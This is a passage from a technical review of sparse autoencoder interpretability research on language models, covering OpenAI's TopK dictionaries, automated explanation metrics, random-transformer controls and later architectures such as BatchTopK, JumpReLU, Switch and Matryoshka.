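To make precision practical to measure, Gao and colleagues stopped using explanations in English. They instead used an improved version of a method from Foote and colleagues' *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes a neuron by the short token patterns that activate it. A simple program can check these patterns against large amounts of text. For example, the earlier paper *N2G* (2023) describes a neuron that activates on "except" when any of several other tokens comes before it.

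The method tests which tokens matter by editing passages that activate the latent. The table gives invented values for a latent that activates on "stop" in "Please don't ever stop".

| Text given to the language model | Latent's value on "stop" |
|---|---|
| Please don't ever stop | 4.0 |
| stop | 0.3 |
| ever stop | 0.5 |
| don't ever stop | 3.6 |
| (padding) ever stop | 0.4 |
| don't (padding) stop | 3.1 |
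| (padding) don't ever stop | 3.5 |

First, the program looks for the shortest ending of the passage that still activates the latent at no less than half its original strength. Here that threshold is 2.0, and the shortest such ending is "don't ever stop". Next, the program replaces each token in turn with a meaningless padding token. Replacing "don't" switches the latent off, so that word must stay. Replacing "ever" has little effect, so the pattern becomes "don't * stop", where the asterisk stands for any token. Finally, the program inserts a padding token at the beginning, which moves everything one place to the right. This doesn't change the result, so the pattern doesn't have to specify a position in the text.

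The researchers repeated this for up to 16 randomly chosen activations of each latent and combined the patterns into one explanation. They used another 16 activations to measure recall. Sixteen examples are plenty for explaining a latent that responds to one phrase, but the examples for a surname latent might be 16 different names, and the explanation would then miss nearly all other surnames.

Gao and colleagues show two GPT-2 latents whose patterns scored very differently. The first latent appears to respond to pranks and puns. Its patterns have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they rarely predict a false activation but miss almost half of the real ones. The second activates on certain digits in dates, timestamps, usernames and serial numbers. Its patterns have a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so the identity of the last few tokens is a poor guide to what it tracks.

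At the same dictionary size and a similar L0, TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents and more than 0.9 times the precision. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. Weak, accidental activations lower recall because they count as real ones but no sensible pattern would predict them. TopK discards many of them because they rank too low. Pruning a trained ReLU autoencoder might therefore close part of the gap.

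Latents were generally easier to describe in this way when the dictionary was larger and k was smaller. An exception was a dictionary with n = 2,048 and k = 512, whose latents also scored well because many of them are active on so many tokens that a pattern matching nearly anything describes them. This is a weakness of the metric. Precision and recall measure only whether a latent is active, so they ignore the variation in its value, which carries most of a dense latent's information.

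The patterns are crude, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. For example, no list of short token sequences can express "a sentence that contradicts the previous one". A low score may therefore mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or only that its meaning is too abstract for the method. In GPT-2 small, earlier layers scored better than later ones, as one would expect if later latents depend less on exact wording.

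The researchers also computed a separate explanation score for 400 random latents from each GPT-2 dictionary. They found it hard to see any trend, although the score partly detected the dense dictionaries.

The researchers were more pessimistic about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. Most of their GPT-2 small latents seemed interpretable even on random activations. But a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that they did not fit one recognisable theme. A latent's strongest activations can share a clear theme even when most of its weaker ones don't, so browsing only the strongest can make a latent seem more interpretable than it is. They thought that better methods, more latents and more training tokens might solve the problem.

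### Running GPT-2 on its explanations

Gao and colleagues used a test called explanation reconstruction to combine two kinds of measurement: downstream loss, which measures how much of the model's performance a dictionary preserves, and precision and recall, which measure how well people can describe its latents. They needed both because a dictionary that preserves performance might have latents that are impossible to understand, and the well-described latents might contribute little to the model. The test replaced every latent's real value with a value predicted from its token patterns, decoded the result, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on it.

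Before decoding, they multiplied each latent's predicted values s by a constant c chosen to bring them as close as possible to the real values a. The squared error E[(a − cs)²] is smallest when

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

Scaling by c limits the harm from an imprecise explanation. Suppose the explanation "stop" predicts a value of 4 on 1,000 tokens, but the latent has that value on only 100 of them and is zero on the others. Then c is 0.1, and the simulated latent has a value of only 0.4 on each of the 1,000 tokens, which also means it recovers little of the real signal. Activations that the explanation misses stay at zero. Recall matters more when a latent is active on many tokens, because there are more activations to miss.

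The best dictionaries in this test had many latents and a small k. With them, GPT-2 predicted text better than a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. In 2024, Gao and colleagues wrote that they could explain more of GPT-2 than bigrams. The ICLR version of their paper adds that most of the autoencoder's reconstruction remains unexplained.

A bigram model is a weak baseline, since the patterns can be longer than two tokens and the last quarter of GPT-2 still runs normally on the simulated activations. But beating it shows that the explanations carry some information the model can use. The test is demanding because every latent has to be simulated, including those nobody would choose as an example.

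### Language models as judges

English descriptions can express much more than token patterns can, and ways of testing them with less compute soon followed. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) treated an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier that should separate text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. They argued that predicting whether a latent is active captures most of what matters, because a latent in a sparse dictionary is zero almost everywhere.

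The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, generates a short description of a latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. A second model then classifies new passages using only that description. In detection, it identifies the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and it predicts whether they are the activating ones. Embedding scoring instead uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to each passage.

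People rated 81 of the explanations, which allowed the researchers to compare each automatic score with human judgment:

| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost of scoring 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, as in Bills and colleagues | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

The costs for the first three methods assume that Llama 70B is the judge. At these prices, detection on a dictionary the size of OpenAI's would cost about $100,000. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more expensive judge that Paulo and colleagues considered, would cost about $37 million.

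Finding enough examples would also be a problem. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, 15 per cent of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never activated. With k = 32, the average latent in a 16-million-latent dictionary would activate only about 19 times in 10 million tokens, fewer than the 40 examples the explainer needs.

#### Which passages the judge sees

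These methods test explanations on text where the latent is inactive, but they can still give the explanation "stop" a high score. Paulo and colleagues compared explanation methods using 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. If the non-activating ones are random 32-token passages, they contain 3,200 tokens, and a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens will usually be absent. The explanation "stop" would then get more than 99 per cent of the answers right, although its precision in ordinary text is 10 per cent. The error would show up only if the test included passages that contain "stop" without "don't" or "can't". Paulo and colleagues acknowledged that the selection of non-activating examples needs improvement.

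Explanations written from the passages that activate a latent most strongly were concise and specific, but often failed to cover weaker activations. This failure doesn't show up in tests that use only strong activations. Explanations written from passages sampled across all activation strengths covered more but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) scored latents with Paulo and colleagues' method and reported an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. The paper attributes the lower recall to explanations that focus on the strongest examples, often from one or a few languages, while the test also includes weaker activations.

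*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations of transcoder latents got higher detection and fuzzing scores than explanations of autoencoder latents, and stayed more accurate where activations were weak. The paper suggests that transcoder latents are more monosemantic over their whole activation range.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish these failures. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the SAEBench interpretability score as the fraction of held-out passages on which the judge correctly predicts whether the latent activates. Missed activations and false positives lower this score equally, so an explanation that is too narrow can get the same score as one that is too broad.

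### Dictionaries of random transformers

An accurate explanation of a latent doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, so if explanation scores measure learned features, their latents should score much lower than those from trained models.

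They used TopK autoencoders with 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream and k = 32, on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, the researchers replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they randomized the other weights in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output. A third used Pythia's weights from before training.

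Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary, and the explanations were scored by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The results did not depend much on dictionary size or the amount of training data.

A control experiment suggests why random models do so well. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise every time the token occurred, fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. In the other random models, a given token always starts from the same vector, and the random weights transform it consistently. This preserves structure already in the text, so a latent can learn to detect a particular token, and a judge can easily describe a latent that activates on one word.

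Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks add sparse structure of their own. In toy experiments, passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. They found some evidence for both explanations and did not decide between them.

The trained and random models did differ in the kinds of latents they produced. For each latent, the researchers measured how widely its activation was spread across vocabulary tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Average interpretability scores don't show this difference, because a latent for the word "the" can score as well as one for sarcasm, or better.

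Heap and colleagues said that their results don't show that dictionaries fail to find learned features. The gap between trained and random models was also larger for small models such as Pythia-70M, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap for a one-layer transformer in 2023. But the gap narrowed as models grew, which raises doubts about using such scores on a model as large as GPT-4.

The result is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's explainability metric. A latent that detects a single token is the easiest kind for Neuron to Graph to describe, so a dictionary for a random transformer would probably score very well. Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and activation functions, but those comparisons do not show how much of the score comes from the text alone. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability researchers to make falsifiable claims,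 and a comparison with a random model is a fairly easy way to test a claim of this kind.

### Ablation sparsity

The fourth metric measures a latent's effect on the output. It is based on the hypothesis that if a language model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect only a few predictions. Gao and colleagues tested this on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They set each latent active on a token to zero, one at a time, and recorded how every logit changed at that token and the next 15.

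Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the researchers subtracted the median logit change at each position. Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens and an ablation changes their logits by 5, 5, 5, 5 and 8. Only the last token has become more likely relative to the others. Subtracting the median gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3, so only that token has a nonzero change. Subtracting the mean, 5.6, would make all five nonzero.

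GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary tokens, so the changes at 16 positions form a vector with N = 804,112 entries. The score is

(L1 / L2)² / N

Here L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. If m entries have the same size a and the others are zero, then L1 = ma and L2 = a√m. This gives (L1/L2)² = m²a² / (ma²) = m, so the score is m/N. The score can be read as the fraction of logits affected, and a lower score means a sparser effect.

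For comparison, suppose every entry is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value is σ√(2/π), so L1 is about Nσ√(2/π), while L2 is about σ√N. The score is then

(N²σ² × 2/π) / (Nσ²) / N = 2/π ≈ 0.64

The latents scored between 10 and 14 per cent. Setting single channels of the residual stream to zero gave about 60 per cent, hardly better than random noise. By this measure, removing a latent has much more specific effects than removing a channel.

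Ten per cent is still a lot of logits. If all the affected ones changed equally, a score of 12 per cent would mean about 6,000 vocabulary tokens at each of the 16 positions. But the score is also about 12 per cent if an ablation changes 100 logits by 1 and all the others by only 0.004, because in the L1 norm the 800,000 tiny changes add up to far more than the 100 large ones. Most people would call only the second effect sparse.

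Larger values of k gave sparser effects, possibly because each latent represents a smaller part of the activation when more are active, so removing it disturbs less. The trend reversed at k = 512, where many latents become dense. Effects were also sparser in later layers, perhaps because a change has fewer remaining layers to spread through.

### What a sparse effect proves

Ablating a latent provides causal evidence, which explaining when it activates cannot. If setting the latent to zero changes a prediction, the part of the activation that the latent represents had some influence on that prediction. Gao and colleagues also noticed that the effects in GPT-2 were typically predictable from the text that activates the latent, as with the quotation latent that promotes closing quotation marks. This agreement is better evidence of a latent's meaning than the sparsity score is, but they reported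 it only as an informal observation.

Sparsity alone proves much less. The score doesn't depend on the size of the effect, since multiplying every change by 0.001 leaves L1/L2 the same, so a latent that the model barely uses can score as well as an important one. It also doesn't depend on which logits change, so fifty unrelated tokens count the same as fifty city names. Some real features ought to have broad effects. If the model represents that a text is in French, removing that information should change the logits of thousands of French and English words. A dictionary that split French into many latents, each promoting a few words, would probably have sparser effects without being a better account of the model.

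The metric probably has one advantage over scores for explanations. In a transformer with random weights, removing any direction should change the logits roughly at random and give a score near 64 per cent. The latents' scores of 10 to 14 per cent therefore probably depend on weights that GPT-2 learned, whereas a good fuzzing score may not.

Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, a more direct test of whether an effect has a meaning. The model being studied writes text with and without a change to the latent. A description of the effect scores well if a judge model finds the description more probable after reading the changed text than after reading the ordinary text. A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be trivial to describe, so they compared interventions of equal strength, measured by the KL divergence between the altered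 and original predictions.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the effects of trained latents were easier to describe than those of latents from a randomly initialised autoencoder, especially under strong interventions. Many latents that scored badly on fuzzing had effects that were easy to describe. One makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the text that activates it has no simple theme. Fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation with scores for how easily the effects could be described. A latent may thus have a clear function in the output even if its input has no good explanation, and Neuron to Graph would count such a latent as a failure.

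On OpenAI's metrics, raising k makes token-pattern explanations worse but the effects of ablation sparser, at least until latents become dense. Probe loss also improves with k over part of the range. A smaller k is therefore better for interpreting latents by what activates them, and a larger one for changing specific outputs. Increasing the number of latents generally improved all the metrics, but some of the improvement in explainability may come from latents that are narrower and closer to single tokens, which random transformers also yield.

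## Architectures that relaxed the fixed number of active latents

The first limitation Gao and colleagues listed was that TopK uses exactly k latents for every token. They would have preferred to constrain only the average. A comma in a stock phrase plausibly needs fewer latents than a technical term in the middle of an argument, so a fixed k would give the comma too many and the technical term too few. Several later designs let the number vary. Others kept k fixed and tried to reduce the encoder's computation, which was the other obstacle to dictionaries much larger than OpenAI's.

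### One budget for a whole batch

BatchTopK makes the smallest change. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) pool the encoder outputs of all the tokens in a training batch and keep the largest ones, regardless of which token they belong to. With k = 2, a batch of three tokens keeps six outputs. The table adds a third token to the earlier invented example and omits negative outputs.

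| Token | Encoder outputs | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 1.7, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.1, 1.7 | 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 |
| B | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.5, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.2 |

Both rules keep six values, but BatchTopK keeps token A's 0.9 instead of token B's 0.2. The average is still two latents per token, so the experimenter sets the sparsity directly, as with TopK, and has no penalty to tune.

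The rule would be awkward to use after training, because the latents active on a sentence would depend on which other sentences were in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold. They record the smallest value kept in each of a number of batches (0.5 in the example) and average these minima. At inference, a latent is active if its value exceeds that average. Unlike the TopK dictionaries on which OpenAI tried a threshold, these dictionaries were trained with a varying number of active latents.

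Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, training each dictionary on a billion tokens. BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error at k = 16, 32 and 64, with 12,288 latents on GPT-2 and 16,384 on Gemma. With k fixed at 32 on GPT-2, it also had a lower reconstruction error and degraded the language model's predictions less at most dictionary sizes between 3,072 and 24,576.

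In these dictionaries, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few were the marker that opens each sequence, which carries almost no information. Most of the gain must still come from reallocating latents among ordinary tokens, because the markers are too few to account for it. In a 128-token sequence with k = 32, a marker that uses one latent frees 31, or about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens.

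BatchTopK keeps OpenAI's AuxK loss with the usual settings. "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" does not test whether people find the latents easier to interpret than TopK's, but it gives the close similarity of the two architectures as a reason to expect them to be about as interpretable.

### A learned threshold for each latent

A few months earlier, the Google DeepMind group behind the Gated autoencoder had dropped the budget altogether. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used the JumpReLU function during training as well as afterwards, and gave every latent its own learned threshold θ. The loss penalises the number of active latents itself:

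L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here ‖z‖₀ is L0 for one token. The penalty doesn't depend on how large the active values are, so it causes no shrinkage. In the earlier example with one latent and an input of strength a, activating the latent at its correct value removes an error of a² and adds λ to the loss. This lowers the total loss when a exceeds √λ. With λ = 0.09, the best threshold is 0.3, and an input of strength 3 still gets a value of 3.

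The difficulty is learning θ by gradient descent. On any given token, a tiny change in the threshold almost never switches a latent on or off, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because a few of them always have values close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

slope = (average benefit at the threshold − λ) × density at the threshold

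The benefit is how much a barely active latent lowers the reconstruction error, and the density measures how often the latent's value falls near θ. If λ is 0.09, an average benefit of 0.06 is smaller than the penalty, so the threshold θ rises, while an average benefit of 0.2 would make it fall.

To estimate the slope from a batch, the researchers use only the values within a narrow window around θ, 0.001 wide in their experiments. They implement this as a straight-through estimator, which Taggart also used for ProLU, but here the invented gradient is justified because it approximates the true gradient of the average loss. Too narrow a window contains few values and makes the estimates noisy, while too wide a window makes them biased. The encoder and decoder directions get no gradient from the L0 penalty, so they are trained only for reconstruction, as under TopK.

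The comparison with TopK used Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. The researchers trained dictionaries on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at three depths, and used OpenAI's AuxK loss for the TopK ones. At equal L0, JumpReLU harmed the language model's predictions less than Gated did, and the same amount as TopK or slightly less. Five people rated 405 latents, and their ratings showed no clear difference between the three designs. The researchers called JumpReLU "a mild improvement", partly because it needs neither AuxK nor the sorting step in TopK. It had few dead latents even without AuxK. A drawback of both JumpReLU and TopK was that they had more latents than Gated that activated on over 10 per cent of tokens, though these never exceeded 0.06 per cent of the dictionary.

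JumpReLU gives up TopK's most convenient property, because the experimenter once again has to search for the λ that produces the desired L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a way round this, a penalty of

λ(L0 / target − 1)²

which pulls L0 towards a chosen target. It adds nothing to the loss when L0 equals the target and 0.04λ when L0 is 20 per cent off.

Neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU is clearly better. In the BatchTopK paper's tests, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on every measure on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better at every k, but JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less at k = 32 and 64. All the dictionaries were trained with the same learning rate, which may have favored one design. Barez and colleagues recommend TopK when compute for tuning is limited and JumpReLU when it is plentiful. They report that, among public collections, Google's Gemma Scope uses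 JumpReLU and Llama Scope uses TopK.

### What happens when k is wrong

All these designs still require someone to choose the average number of active latents, or L0. Researchers have usually treated this choice as a matter of preference between lower error and fewer latents to read. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in 2025 that the choice is more serious, because a dictionary with the wrong L0 learns directions that mix correlated features.

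To see how this can happen, suppose a model has two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length 1. A third of tokens contain only A, a third only B, and a third both. The dictionary has two latents, and the correct solution is one pointing along each feature.

With k = 1, the correct dictionary reconstructs the first two kinds of token perfectly but misses one feature on the third, so its average squared error is 0.33. Training can lower this to 0.13 by learning an incorrect dictionary. One latent stays on B, while the other turns about 32 degrees from A towards B to become a compromise between "A" and "A with B".

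With k = 2, the correct dictionary has zero error, but so does one whose two directions are tilted away from each other, so that a token containing only A needs some of both latents. Both dictionaries have the same loss, so training may settle on either.

The correct average is four latents per three tokens. If the dictionary can use one latent for each simple token and two for the token with both features, only the correct directions give zero error. No fixed k allows this, so the example supports OpenAI's wish to constrain the average instead. It also shows that letting the number of latents vary helps only if the average is about right. In a language model, nobody knows the correct average, and reconstruction error can't be relied on to find it, because the wrong dictionary had the lower error at k = 1.

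The right average number of active latents may change over the course of a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position in a sequence, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. It rose steadily with position in both language models they examined, so a token late in a document seems to carry more concepts than one near the start. TopK gives both tokens the same number of latents. BatchTopK can give the later one more, but its training still treats each token as independent of the ones before it.

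Lubana and colleagues also prove that if activations vary smoothly in at least as many directions as there are active latents, a dictionary with low error has to use different sets of latents for nearby points. A smooth change in the model then looks like an abrupt switch from one set of latents to another. OpenAI's 64-token sequences would have limited the growth with position, which would be greater in long documents.

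### Sending each token to a smaller dictionary

Letting L0 vary does not reduce the computation needed to produce all n encoder outputs. Gao and colleagues hoped to reduce it with a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router picks one of several larger networks to process each input, and the others are not run.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, built one. A Switch autoencoder consists of N small TopK autoencoders, the experts. The router gives each expert a probability,

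p = softmax(W_router(x − b_router))

and sends the activation to the most probable one. That expert's reconstruction, multiplied by its probability, is the output. The multiplication is there for training. Choosing the most probable expert gives no gradient, but scaling the output by the probability does, so the router can learn which choices reduce the error.

Splitting the encoder among N experts reduces its computation by nearly a factor of N. For vectors with 768 entries, the encoder of a dictionary with 16.8 million latents takes about 13 billion multiplications per token. With 64 experts, it takes about 200 million, and the router adds only 49,000. The memory needed for encoder outputs falls by the same factor.

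Left alone, a router may send almost everything to a few experts. Mudide and colleagues add a load-balancing loss,

N × Σ_i f_i P_i

where f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. With two experts, this is 2 if the first gets every token with probability 1, and 1 if the load is even.

The researchers tested Switch autoencoders mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At k = 32, Switch autoencoders often reached the same error as ordinary TopK with about a tenth of the compute. With equal numbers of latents, they did worse than TopK but mostly better than ReLU and Gated autoencoders. On Gemma 2 2B, a Switch autoencoder with eight experts left 4.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.9 per cent for a TopK autoencoder of the same size. The gap was larger outside the residual stream. For the MLP outputs in layer 2 of GPT-2,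 the share of prediction loss recovered was 89 per cent with TopK and 70 per cent with Switch.

Duplication probably explains much of this. If a feature occurs in texts that the router sends to different experts, each of those experts needs its own latent for it. No division of the features into groups avoids the problem, because features from any two groups will sometimes occur together. The researchers counted decoder directions that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another direction in the same dictionary. TopK dictionaries had almost none, while Switch dictionaries had 5 to 10 per cent. The Switch share was lower at higher L0.

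This trade-off could be worthwhile for a dictionary of OpenAI's size, because the gap at equal size narrowed as the dictionaries grew and each expert could have its own GPU. But the compute figures come from counting operations, not from timing a large run, and Mudide and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates might make it harder to steer the model and trace circuits. For example, someone who wanted to switch off a profanity latent would have to find every expert's copy.

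This design keeps much of OpenAI's recipe, including a fixed k and tied initialisation for each expert, an offset that starts at the geometric median, and a learning rate that follows the 1/√n rule. The researchers left out AuxK but suggested that larger models might need it.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address feature absorption, a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow. It arises because a sparse dictionary can use fewer active latents by replacing two general latents with one specific latent. Suppose a model represents a French legal text as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for French and one for law. A large dictionary can learn a single "French law" latent that points halfway between them. The text then needs one active latent instead of two, but the French latent stays off, so anyone using it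 to detect French will miss French legal texts.

The remedy, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) summarise it in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, is to train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. With two levels, the loss is

‖x − x̂_small‖² + ‖x − x̂_full‖²

where x̂_small uses only the first part of the dictionary and x̂_full uses all of it. Suppose the small part has room for French but not for French law. If the French latent stays off on the legal text, the small reconstruction has a squared error of 2. If it activates, the error is 1. The small part is therefore better off keeping French active, and the full dictionary then only needs its other latents to supply the law.

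The method loses some reconstruction accuracy because the first latents have to serve two purposes and the full dictionary can no longer use the most efficient code. The experimenter must also choose the levels. Luo and colleagues used two, with 20 per cent of the latents in the inner dictionary. Because the method changes the loss but not the activation function, it combines easily with BatchTopK, and researchers usually train it that way.

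### Does better reconstruction give better latents?

Nearly every comparison in this line of work has plotted error against L0, though OpenAI had warned that a good tradeoff between the two was not the real goal. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) tested how much the difference matters by comparing ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries, among others, on practical tasks. These include detecting a concept with a few latents, removing a misleading cue from a classifier, making a model forget a subject, and changing one fact about an entity without disturbing the rest.

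Barez and colleagues conclude from it that gains in sparsity and fidelity "do not reliably translate into better downstream performance". On models of about 2 billion parameters, where most of this testing takes place, the ranking of the designs depends strongly on the metric. Matryoshka is the clearest case. It does much better than its rivals on tests of whether a dictionary keeps concepts apart, but a laboratory choosing by the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would have rejected it because its reconstruction is slightly worse.

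Barez and colleagues say that two dictionaries trained in the same way from different random starts can differ substantially, and that few comparisons check whether the gap between two designs is larger than that variation. The small differences between BatchTopK, JumpReLU and TopK may therefore not show that one design is better. Most of the evidence also comes from the Gemma and Llama model families. If OpenAI had used BatchTopK, which appeared a few months later, its GPT-4 dictionary would probably have had slightly lower reconstruction error, but the evidence doesn't show that its latents would have been better.

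### Variants from 2026

Some of the newest designs bring back ideas that TopK was supposed to make unnecessary. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) keeps the fixed k and AuxK but restores a sparsity penalty, applying one of two versions to the encoder outputs before TopK selects from them.

The first is an L1 penalty on the values that TopK discards. For token A in the table, with k = 2, these are 0.9 and 0.3. Ordinary TopK training does nothing to reduce these values, but the penalty pushes them towards zero. It doesn't directly shrink the selected values. It also skips latents that TopK doesn't select for any token in the batch, because pushing those down further would kill them.

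The second version penalises L1/L2, the ratio whose square OpenAI used to count the logits affected by an ablation. For token A the squared ratio is 25/8.2, or about 3, so roughly three latents matter. If the values 0.9 and 0.3 fell to zero, it would be about 2. Multiplying all the values by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so shrinking them all in proportion doesn't reduce this penalty either.

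The experiments used image embeddings from three vision models, with 8,192 latents and k of 32, 64 and 128. The main score measured how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. For a supervised vision transformer on ImageNet at k = 32, the L1 penalty raised this score from 0.35 to 0.47 without harming reconstruction. For SigLIP2, another of the three, the score rose only from 0.586 to 0.594. The ratio penalty gave smaller gains, and none in two SigLIP2 cases, but it made the dictionaries less sensitive to changing k after training, which was the purpose of OpenAI's Multi-TopK. It also tended to produce more dead latents. Both penalties reintroduce a coefficient to tune, and Jacquier and colleagues have not shown that either helps on a language model.

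*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* removes k. Its autoencoder compares the activation with every dictionary entry, as an attention step would, and passes the scores through a function called sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining values add up to 1. For token A, the threshold is 1.4, which leaves two latents with values of 0.7 and 0.3. Token B's scores are closer together, and three latents remain active.

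The number of active latents adapts to the token without a penalty or a budget, but it also depends on the scale of the scores. Tripling token A's scores would leave only one latent active. The model learns that scale during training, so the experimenter loses the direct control of L0 that made TopK attractive.

On GPT-2 small, the paper reports a lower reconstruction error than TopK and BatchTopK at all four dictionary sizes it tested. But when the dictionary grows from 3,072 to 6,144 latents, the new method's error rises from 0.005 to 0.038 and TopK's rises from 0.014 to 0.059. At 12,288 latents, both errors fall below their values at 3,072. OpenAI's scaling laws and the replication on text embeddings suggest that error should fall steadily as the dictionary grows. Something other than dictionary size probably varied between these runs, and until it is identified, the comparison is weak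 evidence for sparsemax.

BeFOND replaces the encoder and does not fix the number of active latents. Each latent instead has a learned prior probability of being active. Vafaii and colleagues report that on Gemma-2-2B it beat BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU dictionaries on sparse probing and on RAVEL, SAEBench's test of changing one fact about an entity. A change to the learning rule gives rare latents the same effective learning rate as common ones, which would be valuable in a dictionary where the average latent is active on one token in half a million.

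A better encoder alone may not recover the true features. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower, iterative search. The search still failed to recover the true features because the dictionary itself was flawed. BeFOND's repeated updates also involve all the latents several times, so it increases the computation that OpenAI most wanted to reduce, whereas Switch decreases it. BeFOND's largest reported dictionary is 1/32 the size of OpenAI's.

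Two further designs drop the assumption that each token stands alone. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation. They use an attention step to predict what they can from the context, and apply a sparse code only to what is new at the current token. Luo and colleagues achieve something similar with one extra number per latent. They start from BatchTopK and give latent j a running state,

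h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

where a_j(t) is its ordinary activation at token t, and λ_j, which the model learns, is between 0 and 0.999. The decoder reads h instead of a. With λ_j = 0.9, an activation of 10 adds 1 to the state, and half of that has decayed after about seven tokens. With λ_j = 0.999, the half-life is almost 700 tokens.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most latents became fast during training and behaved like those of an ordinary dictionary. A small group was slow and tracked information such as a document's subject. In a test on prompt injection, where an attacker hides hostile instructions in text the model reads, the slow latents still showed traces of the attack long after it had passed. Reconstruction was about as good as with the standard designs.

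This design also makes L0 harder to interpret. BatchTopK allows an average of 20 new activations per token, but the decoder also uses what remains of earlier activations, so more than 20 latents contribute to each reconstruction. When Luo and colleagues restricted the decoder to 20 entries per token, the error stayed within the range of the standard dictionaries.

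## Whether the latents are stable units of the model

The case for ever larger dictionaries assumes that a language model represents text with a definite set of sparse features. Gao and colleagues wrote that because a model learns many concepts, only a very large autoencoder can recover all the relevant ones. Bricken and colleagues had gone further in 2023, conjecturing that a big enough dictionary might find the true features, in which case its latents would be the model's own units.

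A complete list of the model's units would make strong safety claims possible. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions the hope of verifying that a model will never lie, which seems to presuppose a single correct decomposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (without smaller parts). If latents are canonical, retraining should produce the same ones, a large enough dictionary should leave nothing out, and no latent should split into simpler ones.

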